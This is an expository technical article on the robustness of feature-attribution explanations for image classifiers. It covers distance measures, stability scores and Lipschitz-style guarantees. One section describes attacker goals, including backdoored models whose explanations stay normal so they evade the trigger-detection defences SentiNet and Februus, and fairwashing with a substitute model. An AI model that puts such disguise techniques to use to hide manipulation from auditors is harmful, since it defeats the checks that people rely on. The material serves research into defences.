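# Robustness of explanations: how it is defined, how the definitions relate, and what each guarantees

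## Explanations and the ways they can be attacked

In machine learning, the robustness of explanations concerns how much the explanation of a model's prediction may change when the input or the model changes slightly. Most of these explanations give each input feature a score for its importance to the prediction. For example, after a model labels a photograph "horse", a separate procedure scores every pixel for its importance to that label. The scores make a heatmap when laid over the photograph as colours. A set of such scores is called an attribution, and the procedure that computes it is called an explanation method.

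Developers use attributions to check what a model has learned. Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), describes a classifier that seemed to recognise horses but relied on a horse photographer's watermark. Users also rely on attributions. Noppel cites an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which 410 participants picked mushrooms in a virtual forest and used an AI app to help decide which ones to eat. Participants who also saw heatmaps had better calibrated trust in the app.

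Both uses assume that a tiny change to the photograph would leave the heatmap much the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that this is often false. The paper calls an interpretation fragile if, for a given image, someone can produce a second image that looks the same to people and gets the same label from the network, but has a substantially different interpretation. It found this fragility in several widely used explanation methods on two standard image collections. As an example of the harm, it describes a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from a heatmap, which an invisible change to the scan can shift.

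The problem persists despite many attempted remedies. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reviews several, including smoother activation functions and penalty terms added during training. Smoother activation functions can reduce the model's performance, and penalty terms are hard to scale.

### The classifier and the explanation method

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, $F(x)$. An explanation method takes the same $x$ and returns an attribution, $h(x)$. The attribution may be shorter than the input because most methods score whole pixels or patches of pixels rather than each colour value.

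The explanation $h$ depends on the model as well as the input. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write an explanation as $g(f, x)$, where an attacker can change the explanation by changing either the model $f$ or the input $x$. When the model is fixed, the shorter $h(x)$ is enough.

The explanation methods discussed here are all post-hoc, so they are applied to a finished model that was not designed to be explainable. This makes them widely applicable, but Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") that the prediction and the explanation are computed separately and can fail to match. An attacker can exploit this to make the model output one thing while the explanation points to another.

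Six methods recur in this literature. In what follows, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the class under explanation.

Plain gradients are the simplest explanations. The importance of feature $i$ is the size of the derivative, $|\partial s(x)/\partial x_i|$, which measures how fast the score would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount. In deep networks these derivatives are noisy, and the heatmaps look speckled. Noppel cautions that theorems about the raw gradient do not automatically carry over to the method as people actually run it, which takes absolute values, keeps only the largest value among a pixel's colour channels and rescales the result.

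SmoothGrad averages gradient attributions to reduce their noise. It makes many copies of the input, typically about 50, adds random noise to each, and returns the mean of their gradient attributions. The same averaging works with any other explanation method.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

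$$h(x)_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A feature can matter a great deal but have a gradient near zero at $x$ because the score has already levelled off there. The sum along the path includes the effect the feature had before that point. The attributions add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, so the method divides this difference among the features. The user chooses the baseline, and a different baseline gives a different attribution.

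Grad-CAM applies to networks with convolutional layers, whose internal activations form small maps of the image. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the maps together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmaps are coarse and smooth, and they depend on the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" each cover the matching animal.

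LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It divides the image into patches, makes many copies (about 2,000 by default) with random patches greyed out, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those scores and uses its weights as the attribution. Photographs full of grey patches resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's scores for them may be unreliable.

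*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of SHAP that works like LIME but weights the copies differently. This weighting makes the fitted weights equal to Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout.

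These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings). Warnecke and colleagues give a starker example from a system that searches program code for security flaws, where two variables count towards the prediction under one method but against it under LIME. Since there is no agreed correct attribution to measure deviations from, definitions of robustness compare a method's explanation at $x$ with the same method's explanation at some other input.

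### Measuring distance

That comparison needs two distances, one between inputs and one between attributions.

The distance between two inputs is usually measured by an $L_p$ norm of their difference. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_0$ (which is not strictly a norm) counts the features that changed. These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.01 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.01 and an $L_2$ distance of about 3.9, while changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both norms. An input radius δ, the largest distance at which two inputs still count as close, must therefore be stated with its norm. Ghorbani and colleagues chose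 $L_\infty$ because it tightly controls the change to each feature. For images and sound, there are also measures designed to track what people perceive.

Attributions raise a further difficulty, since doubling every score leaves the message unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore divide each attribution by its total before they compare. Four measures are common after that:

- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores.
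- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores overall scale.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed order).
- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that the two attributions have in common.

Take a model with five features and three attributions, each with a total of 1:

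$$a = (0.22,\ 0.21,\ 0.20,\ 0.19,\ 0.18)$$
$$b = (0.18,\ 0.19,\ 0.20,\ 0.21,\ 0.22)$$
$$c = (0.90,\ 0.04,\ 0.03,\ 0.02,\ 0.01)$$

| Comparison | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.06 | 0.01 | −1 | 0% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1 | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$, each stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1.58 | 0.67 | −1 | 0% |

The attributions $a$ and $b$ are nearly the same by the first two measures. No score differs by more than 0.04, and both give all five features about equal importance. But their rankings are exact opposites, so a user who sees only the top two features sees two entirely different explanations. The attributions $a$ and $c$ rank the features identically but are very different by the first two measures, because $c$ gives almost all the importance to one feature.

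The last row is based on Noppel's observation that heatmap software usually stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. He infers that definitions do not strictly need to allow for a difference in scale, which they otherwise do by letting one attribution be multiplied by any positive number. This inference calls for care because stretching also subtracts the lowest score, and in the example it turned two nearly equal attributions into mirror images.

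The choice of measure depends on how the reader will use the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues used rank correlation because explanation methods rank all the features by importance, and top-k overlap because in many settings only the most important features are of interest. However, a theorem proved for a true distance need not hold for the measure an experimenter reports. Many proofs about robustness use the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cosine distance violates this rule: the distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.29, and from (1, 1) to (0, 1) is another 0.29, but the distance directly from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1. Rank correlation and top-k overlap also fail to give true distances, because they do not distinguish $a$ from $c$.

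### What an attacker can change

Ordinary noise can disturb an explanation, but much of the research assumes an attacker who disturbs it on purpose. Noppel classifies these attackers by which part of the system they can access.

The most studied attacks change the input. The attacker alters it within some limit, commonly a small distance in one of the norms above, so that a person notices nothing. Under other limits, the attacker may control only one patch of the image, or may need a single alteration that works on every input. Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model's parameters, from full access to none.

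Changing the training data is a more indirect route, because someone else then trains the model, and it is also the least explored. Noppel describes one early attack of this kind as resource-intensive and able to affect only a few inputs. A master's thesis he supervised altered a model's explanations in some settings, but the attack failed when the victim's machine had a different type of graphics card. Noppel and two co-authors have also extended training-data attacks to LIME and SHAP. These results show that such attacks are possible, but nobody has yet established how practical they are.

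An attacker with access to the model can alter its parameters or replace it. To pass the victim's acceptance test, the resulting model must be about as accurate as one trained honestly or, under a stricter test, give the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs, including those the original gets wrong. Some attacks change both the model and the input. In a backdoor attack, the altered model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

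The last possibility is that the attacker controls the whole system, including the step that produces the explanation. The standard example is fairwashing, in which a company makes a decision with a biased model but issues an explanation computed from an unbiased substitute that reaches the same decision. Noppel points out that this capability can't be ranked against control of the training data, because running one's own system doesn't give control over another party's training set. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger listed three capabilities and mentioned training data only in passing, under the model; the dissertation treats it as a separate capability.

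### What an attacker wants

An attacker can try to change the prediction, preserve it, or be indifferent to it, and has the same three options for the explanation. Noppel distinguishes five goals.

| Goal | Prediction | Explanation | Example of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | changed | ignored | Malware passes as harmless software |
| Explanation-only | ignored | changed | The heatmap marks the wrong region, whatever the label |
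| Prediction-preserving | kept | changed | The diagnosis stays "malignant" and the marked site moves |
| Explanation-preserving | changed | kept | A wrong label comes with an ordinary-looking heatmap |
| Dual | changed | changed | A wrong label comes with a heatmap that draws attention away from the cause |

Keeping both the prediction and the explanation unchanged is not an attack. The prediction-only attack is the classic adversarial example and needs no explanation method. The explanation-only goal is another addition the dissertation makes to the 2024 paper. Baniecki and Biecek divide backdoor attacks in much the same way, calling the prediction-preserving kind "fooling", the dual kind "red-herring" and the explanation-preserving kind "full disguise".

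Explanation-preserving attacks keep the explanation intact to hide the manipulation. The heatmap for a manipulated input otherwise tends to highlight exactly where the manipulation is, and some defences use heatmaps to search for triggers. In experiments that Noppel reports, backdoored models evaded two such defences, SentiNet and Februus.

"Keeping" an explanation can mean more than one thing. The attacker could aim for the regions that a human expert would mark as relevant, but Noppel argues that this might reveal the attack, because honestly trained models do not necessarily highlight those regions. It is safer to imitate the explanation that an honestly trained model would have given, including its quirks. A definition of robustness that hinders one of the five goals can help another, so a defender faces conflicting demands. A later section discusses this conflict.

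Attacks that aim to change the explanation can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one fixed explanation, such as a bright square in a corner, and tries to make every manipulated input produce it. In an untargeted attack, any explanation far from the original will do. Pushing the k most important features out of the top k is untargeted because many different attributions would achieve it.

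A semi-targeted attack falls between these. The attacker fixes a rule that turns each original explanation into its own target. One such rule is inversion, which makes important features unimportant and unimportant features important. Another rule lowers the scores in the one patch that the attacker has altered and leaves the rest of the heatmap unchanged. Semi-targeted and targeted attacks differ only over many inputs, because for a single input the rule produces just one target.

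What counts as a successful attack depends on whether the attacker wants a particular explanation or any wrong one. Some target explanations may be impossible for any attacker to produce, and Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of one that assigns zero importance to everything. To test a targeted attack fairly, they suggest using the genuine explanation of another ordinary input as the target, which guarantees at least that the target is plausible. A simpler version of the same distinction applies to predictions, where the attacker wants either one particular wrong class or any wrong class.

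### Robust, faithful, and "attributionally robust"

A robust explanation may not be faithful. Robustness concerns how an explanation method's outputs relate to one another, while faithfulness concerns how well an output reflects what the model computes. A method that returned the same heatmap for every input would be perfectly robust but useless. Warnecke and colleagues list descriptive accuracy, their term for how well an explanation captures the features relevant to a prediction, separately from stability and robustness. An explanation can also be faithful without being robust. A gradient gives the model's local slope exactly, so it must change sharply wherever the slope does. For this reason, Baniecki and Biecek attribute the fragility that Ghorbani and colleagues found to the network itself. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the prevailing notion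 of robustness largely ignores differences in the model's output, and they want a measure that exposes weaknesses of the attribution method rather than those of the network. Their objection is persuasive, because if two similar scans are both classified as "malignant", one with a score of 0.99 and the other with 0.55, a changed explanation may well be the correct one.

Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors had been using the phrase "attributional robustness" for different definitions. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the explanation changes by at most a constant K times the change in the input. Ivankay and colleagues, and Sarkar and colleagues, use it to mean that the explanation changes by at most a fixed tolerance ε among inputs that are close together and have the same predicted class. Levine and colleagues use this second definition without the condition on the class, and don't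 name it.

A change in an explanation can stay within the tolerance ε but exceed the ratio K, or the reverse. Suppose that K is 10, ε is 0.1, and inputs within a distance of 1 count as close. If an input moves by 0.001, its class stays the same, and its explanation moves by 0.05, the change is within the tolerance but is five times the 0.01 that the ratio allows. If the input instead moves by 0.5 and the explanation by 2, the change is within the 5 that the ratio allows but is 20 times the tolerance. One can prove that some of these definitions imply others, but only after specifying suitable values of K, δ and ε. Noppel and Wressnegger count the same formula with different values, or with a different distance measure, as a different definition.

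## Stability estimated from random noise

The simplest way to check whether an explanation is stable is to change the input slightly, run the explanation method again, and measure how much the explanation changes. Researchers proposed several scores of this kind between 2018 and 2022. Some divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. A score can be the largest change found, the average change, or how often the change stays within a limit.

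### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the nearby input at which the explanation changes most per unit of distance:

$$\hat K(x) = \max_{0 < \|x'-x\| \le \delta} \frac{\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

A value of 10 means that, for every input within δ of $x$, the explanation moves at most ten times as far as the input does. The definition covers only inputs within this radius because very different inputs need not have similar explanations.

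This maximum is hard to find because many explanation methods have no usable gradient and each run takes time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial input based on the results so far. They allowed 200 trials per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP, and let each feature change by at most 0.1. Later measures use random draws instead.

Tiny changes make little sense for categorical data, such as the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, so the maximum was taken over the real examples in the test set (about 600) that lay within δ of $x$. This is easy to compute, but it depends on which examples the test set contains.

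Most of the seven methods tested had poor stability. Adding Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's predicted probability but dramatically changed some explanations, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect on the score. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly identical image whose predicted probability was 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, yet its gradient heatmap looked very different. Overall, methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than those that use gradients.

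Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't give an ideal value for $\hat K$ and use it only to compare methods. These comparisons require care because $\hat K$ depends on the scale of the scores. They also doubt that a low value is always desirable. If a model reacts to background noise, a developer debugging it needs an explanation that includes the noise, while someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs one that leaves it out.

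### Maximum and average sensitivity

For some common models, the ratio has no upper limit. Networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders. Two inputs on either side of a border can be as close as one likes while the gap between their gradients stays the same. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoided this problem by dropping the division:

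$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta} \|h(x')-h(x)\|$$

This maximum sensitivity is finite whenever the attribution scores have a limit. If $K$ is the true largest ratio within δ of $x$, then $S_{\max}(x) \le K\delta$. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean over randomly drawn neighbours:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|$$

The average depends on how one draws $x'$, so a reported value needs the noise distribution beside it.

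To estimate the maximum, Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random inputs, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. They rescaled every explanation to length 1 and kept the largest of the 50 distances from the original input's explanation. At that length, two explanations at right angles are 1.41 apart and two opposite ones are 2 apart. The table gives their results, averaged over 50 images, for attributions multiplied by the pixel values.

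| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Plain gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

A distance of 1.15 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, so some of these explanations had little in common with the original. The figures reported by Yeh and colleagues show that SmoothGrad did not improve sensitivity for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, although they write that it improved sensitivity for every method and data set.

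A constant heatmap has a sensitivity of zero, so Yeh and colleagues paired the score with a measure of faithfulness. An attribution implies a forecast: if someone subtracts a change $I$ from the input, the model's score should fall by the sum of each feature's attribution times its change. Infidelity is the mean squared error of this forecast over random changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I\cdot h(x) - (s(x)-s(x-I)))^2\big]$$

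Smoothing can improve stability and reduce infidelity at the same time, as an example from Yeh and colleagues shows. Their function takes two numbers but depends on only one of them at a time, and which one it depends on switches whenever the difference between them passes a whole number. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second number is irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) it is (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which is steadier and closer to how the function behaves over larger changes.

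They also proved that the maximum sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average of the original explanation's maximum sensitivities at the surrounding points. Smoothing therefore helps most where the instability is confined to a few places. In their experiments, SmoothGrad reduced the infidelity of plain gradients from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet.

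### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

A maximum reflects a single bad neighbour, however rare. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, instead asked how often a pair of inputs meets the limit. They took the idea from earlier work by Mangal and colleagues on models. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for pairs drawn from the data distribution $D$,

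$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\big[\,|s(x)-s(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|\le\delta\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

So at most a share α of the close pairs may break the limit. For explanations, Khan and colleagues call the corresponding share astuteness:

$$A_{\delta,K} = \Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\big[\,\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|\le\delta\,\big]$$

Astuteness runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from pairs of real data points, with no added noise. Khan and colleagues estimated it with δ set to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close. A score at that radius measures how explanations vary across ordinary inputs but gives little information about how they respond to changes too small to see.

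Khan and colleagues' main result is that a smooth model has astute explanations. The argument is simplest for methods that score a feature by setting it to zero and recording how far the model's score falls. If two inputs are a distance $t$ apart, the model's scores for them differ by at most $Lt$. Setting the same feature to zero in both inputs cannot move them farther apart, so their new scores also differ by at most $Lt$. The two attributions of that feature therefore differ by at most $2Lt$. Over all $d$ features, the straight-line distance between the attributions is at most $2\sqrt{d}\,Lt$, which gives $K = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$. Khan and colleagues obtain the same constant for SHAP, and half of it for RISE, which averages the model's score over random maskings that keep the feature.

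The bound is loose for large inputs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows the explanation to change 776 times as fast as the model's score.

The argument also has a gap when the model's smoothness is known only on the data. An image with a feature set to zero may be unlike anything in the data, and the model may behave erratically there. Khan and colleagues add an assumption about such masked inputs for SHAP, and they prove the RISE result only for models that always meet the smoothness limit. They claim to need no extra assumption for methods that remove one feature at a time, but a small example contradicts this. Let the score be $s(x) = \max(0, 1-x_1)\sin(1000\,x_2)$, and suppose both features always lie between 1 and 2 in the data. The score is then 0 on all the data, so the model is perfectly smooth there. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives $\sin(1000\,x_2)$, so the attribution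 of the first feature is $-\sin(1000\,x_2)$, which can swing from −1 to 1 when $x_2$ moves by about 0.003.

The experiments do support the general link. Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on its Lipschitz constant. The stronger the limit, the smaller the $K$ at which astuteness reached 1. Of the explanation methods they compared, RISE was the least astute and CXPlain, which estimates the effect of removing single features, was the most astute. On four tabular data sets, LIME was more astute than SHAP for every neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of the four when the model was a logistic regression. Such a score therefore depends on both the method and the model. It can also depend on a software setting. LIME for tabular data can sort feature values into bins, and two nearly equal inputs that fall into different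 bins may get completely different explanations.

### Turning a yes-or-no definition into a score

A definition such as "the explanation changes by at most ε" either holds or fails. Noppel lists ways to turn it into a number. One is to calculate the share of pairs of inputs that pass. Another is to measure how far each pair exceeds the limit and report the average or worst value. Each of these scores can weight all pairs equally or by how likely the inputs are.

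The choice can reverse which of two explanation methods appears more stable. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.1 and both methods are tested on 1,000 pairs. With method A, the explanation changes by 0.05 for 990 pairs and by 1.1 for the other ten. With method B, it changes by 0.11 for every pair. For the weighted column, suppose the ten pairs with a change of 1.1 involve inputs a tenth as likely as the rest.

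| Score | Method A, unweighted | Method A, weighted | Method B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that pass | 99% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Average shortfall | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Worst shortfall | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Method A is almost perfect when measured by the share of pairs, but a hundred times worse than B when measured by the unweighted worst shortfall. The two score the same on the unweighted average. Weighting pairs by how often they occur makes sense for accidental noise, which seldom produces the rare ones. But an attacker can choose the ten bad pairs every time, so their rarity doesn't matter. Astuteness is a weighted share, because its pairs are drawn from the data. Maximum sensitivity is the unweighted worst shortfall for a tolerance of zero.

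### Why sampling misses the worst case

Every input that an evaluator samples lies within the radius, so the largest change among the samples can't exceed the true maximum, but it can fall well short. More samples can only raise the estimate, and no finite number guarantees that it reaches the true maximum. The same is true of Bayesian optimisation, which also tries a limited number of inputs. The inequality $S_{\max} \le K\delta$ holds for the true $K$, so if an estimate of $K$ is too low, multiplying it by δ may give a value smaller than $S_{\max}$.

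The shortfall can be enormous in high dimensions. Suppose that an explanation responds linearly to the input, and only along one direction. The worst step of a given length points along that direction. A random step of the same length points mostly elsewhere, and only its component along the sensitive direction has any effect. In $d$ dimensions, the component of a random step of length 1 is close to a normal variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The mean absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the average effect, as a fraction of the worst, is about

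$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, an average random step moves the explanation about 0.2% as far as the worst step does. The largest effect among 50 random steps is only about 0.6% of the worst case, and among a million steps it is about 1.3%. The chance that a single random step has even half the worst-case effect is less than 1 in $10^{9000}$.

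The example is an extreme case. If an explanation responded equally in all directions, a random step would change it as much as the worst one, and real explanations may fall anywhere in between. The gap between the average and worst case also depends on the norm. Suppose the noise changes every input number independently by up to 0.1, and the explanation responds to just one of them. Random noise then moves that number by 0.05 on average, which is half the worst case. If the sensitive direction instead spreads evenly over all the numbers, the worst case is over 800 times the average. An explanation that responds nonlinearly can be even harder to test, because it may change sharply in a tiny region that no sample hits.

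Random sampling suits a user who faces accidental noise, because it directly estimates how often the explanation will change too much. If 50 random changes all leave the explanation within the tolerance, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such changes would break it. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. The samples must resemble the noise that will actually occur, however. A test with Gaussian noise gives no evidence that the explanation is stable under image compression or a shifted camera.

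Günther, Szabados and colleagues point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) that an explanation can be stable and faithful but still trivial. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have made the prediction to a less complex set. By this standard, the gradient at one point is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable. One remedy they offer is for the developer to attest that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. A good score on 50 samples doesn't justify that promise, because the rest of the neighbourhood is unchecked.

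A good score offers almost no assurance against an attacker. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can often compute the sensitive direction instead of guessing it. In the one-direction example, random steps would change the explanation by only 0.001 on average, but a chosen step of the same length would change it by 0.49. A bad score is more conclusive, because if even one sampled neighbour changes the explanation by more than the limit, the definition fails at that input and an attacker could use the same neighbour.

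## Worst-case limits on how far an explanation may change

A worst-case definition limits how far an explanation may change, and the limit must hold for every input that the definition covers, including inputs that random sampling would almost never find. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three such limits, which they call constraints. Each compares the explanations of two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. With $d_X$ for the distance between inputs and $d_E$ for the distance between explanations, and leaving aside a scaling factor that comes in below, the constraints are:

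- Lipschitz: $d_E(h(x), h(x')) \le K\,d_X(x, x')$
- Similarity: $d_E(h(x), h(x')) \le \varepsilon$
- Equality: $h(x) = h(x')$

Under similarity, the explanation may jump by up to ε between two almost identical inputs. The Lipschitz constraint rules out any such jump.

### A neuron with a kink and a smooth one

A single ReLU neuron with one input shows the difference. It returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its gradient is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Any two of these gradients differ by at most 1, so the neuron meets similarity with ε = 1. This guarantee rules nothing out, because 0 and 1 are the only gradients the neuron has. No smaller ε works for two inputs on opposite sides of zero, however close they are.

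No Lipschitz constant works either. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 are 0.002 apart and their gradients are 1 apart, a ratio of 500. For −0.000001 and 0.000001 the ratio is 500,000, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach zero from opposite sides. The gradients are equal for any two inputs with the same sign and differ for any two with opposite signs.

The Softplus function rounds off the kink:

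$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

A larger β makes the function sharper and closer to ReLU. The gradient, $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It is steepest at $x = 0$, where its slope is β/4, so the neuron meets the Lipschitz constraint with K = β/4. Noppel set β to 8 in his experiments on backdoors. For a single neuron, that gives K = 2, so inputs 0.1 apart have gradients at most 0.2 apart.

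| Neuron | K | Limit for inputs 0.1 apart | Largest actual change at that distance | Largest gap between its output and ReLU's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.693 |
| Softplus, β = 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.087 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.987 | 0.007 |
| ReLU | none | none | 1 | 0 |

With β = 100 the Lipschitz constraint still holds, but at this distance it rules nothing out, because it allows a change of 2.5 and no change can exceed 1. A small β gives a useful limit but makes the neuron behave less like the original.

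### The free scaling factor

In Noppel and Wressnegger's own formulas, the second explanation may first be multiplied by any positive number γ. Similarity then requires only that

$$\text{some } \gamma > 0 \text{ satisfies } d_E(h(x), \gamma h(x')) \le \varepsilon$$

and the other two constraints change in the same way. The purpose is to ignore differences in overall scale.

But γ can also be close to zero, which shrinks the second explanation to almost nothing and leaves a distance of roughly the length of $h(x)$. If that length is below ε, the two explanations count as similar whatever $h(x')$ is. Suppose that ε is 0.2, $h(x)$ is (0.06, 0.08) and $h(x')$ is (−0.6, −0.8), which points in the opposite direction. With γ = 0.01 the distance is 0.11, so the explanations count as similar. Swapping the inputs changes the result, because no positive multiple of (0.06, 0.08) comes within 1 of (−0.6,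 −0.8). The Lipschitz constraint has the same defect for any $x'$ that lies farther from $x$ than the length of $h(x)$ divided by K.

If γ can be chosen freely, the constraints become too easy for the single neuron to meet. All gradients of the Softplus neuron are positive, so a suitable γ turns any one of them into any other, and the neuron meets even the equality constraint for every pair of inputs and every β. The ReLU neuron has a gradient of 0 at every negative input, and a small enough γ brings any other gradient arbitrarily close to 0. It therefore meets the Lipschitz constraint around every negative input, with any K above zero. The example above avoids both of these absurd results by keeping γ at 1.

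For attributions with several features, the remedy is to normalise every attribution and then set γ to 1. Dividing each attribution by its length avoids the distortion that rescaling its scores to run from 0 to 1 can cause. If γ could still vary, the distance between two attributions of length 1 could shrink to almost 1 whether they were at right angles or opposite, so the constraint would no longer distinguish an unrelated explanation from a reversed one.

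Normalisation has its own problems. An attribution of all zeros has no direction, so it needs a separate rule. Where the model is nearly flat, normalisation can make tiny differences large. For example, the gradients (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart before normalisation and 1.41 apart after it. K also still depends on the units of the input. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies all input distances by 255, which divides the K of a normalised explanation by 255.

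A single feature always has the normalised score 1 or −1, so the running example needs a second feature. The model's score is now the sum of $x_2$ and the neuron's output for $x_1$. With a ReLU neuron, the gradient jumps from (0, 1) for negative $x_1$ to (1, 1) for positive $x_1$, a distance of 0.77 after normalisation. With a Softplus neuron and β = 8, the normalised gradient changes smoothly and has K = 1.66.

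### From one neuron to a network

In a network, the matrix of second derivatives takes the place of the neuron's slope β/4. This matrix, the Hessian $H$, records how fast each component of the gradient changes as each input feature changes. Adding up those changes along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$ gives the whole change in a gradient explanation:

$$h(x') - h(x) = \int_0^1 H\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)(x'-x)\,dt$$

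The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the spectral norm of the Hessian $H$ is at most K everywhere on the line, the explanation moves at most K times as far as the input. The limit depends on the largest spectral norm along the line, so computing the Hessian only at $x$ is not enough.

For a Softplus neuron with many inputs and a list of weights $w$, the spectral norm of the Hessian is at most $\beta\|w\|^2/4$. Weights of length 3 and β = 8 give K = 18. For a network with one hidden layer, whose score is a weighted sum of such neurons, it is enough to add up their limits:

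$$K = \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_i |v_i|\,\|w_i\|^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight of neuron $i$ in the sum. The limit does not account for cancellation between neurons, so it can be far too high.

Other explanation methods need their own derivation. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path, which removes the jumps in some cases but not in general. It removes them for the single ReLU neuron with a baseline of 0, because the attribution equals the neuron's output, which has K = 1. It does not remove them for the score $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0). At (1, 1.001), the whole path lies where the score is flat, and the attribution is (0, 0). At (1.001, 1), the whole path lies on the other side of the kink, and the attribution is (1.001, −1). Between these two inputs, the score rises by 0.001 and the attribution moves by 1.41.

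### How curvature limits the change

The Hessian limit covers every pair of inputs, but an attacker who must preserve the prediction can use only some of them. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) bases a geometric argument on this restriction. Suppose the attacker keeps the score of the winning class exactly constant. All inputs with that score form a surface, much as all points at one height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point, so an attacker who moves along the surface can turn the gradient only as fast as the surface bends.

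In the two-feature example, the surface of constant score is a line. With the ReLU neuron, this line runs level until $x_1 = 0$, then turns downwards by 45 degrees at a corner. The gradient turns by the same angle, which is the jump of 0.77. With the Softplus neuron and β = 8, the corner becomes a bend whose curvature never exceeds 1.54 (a circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$), so moving 0.1 along the line changes the normalised gradient by at most 0.154.

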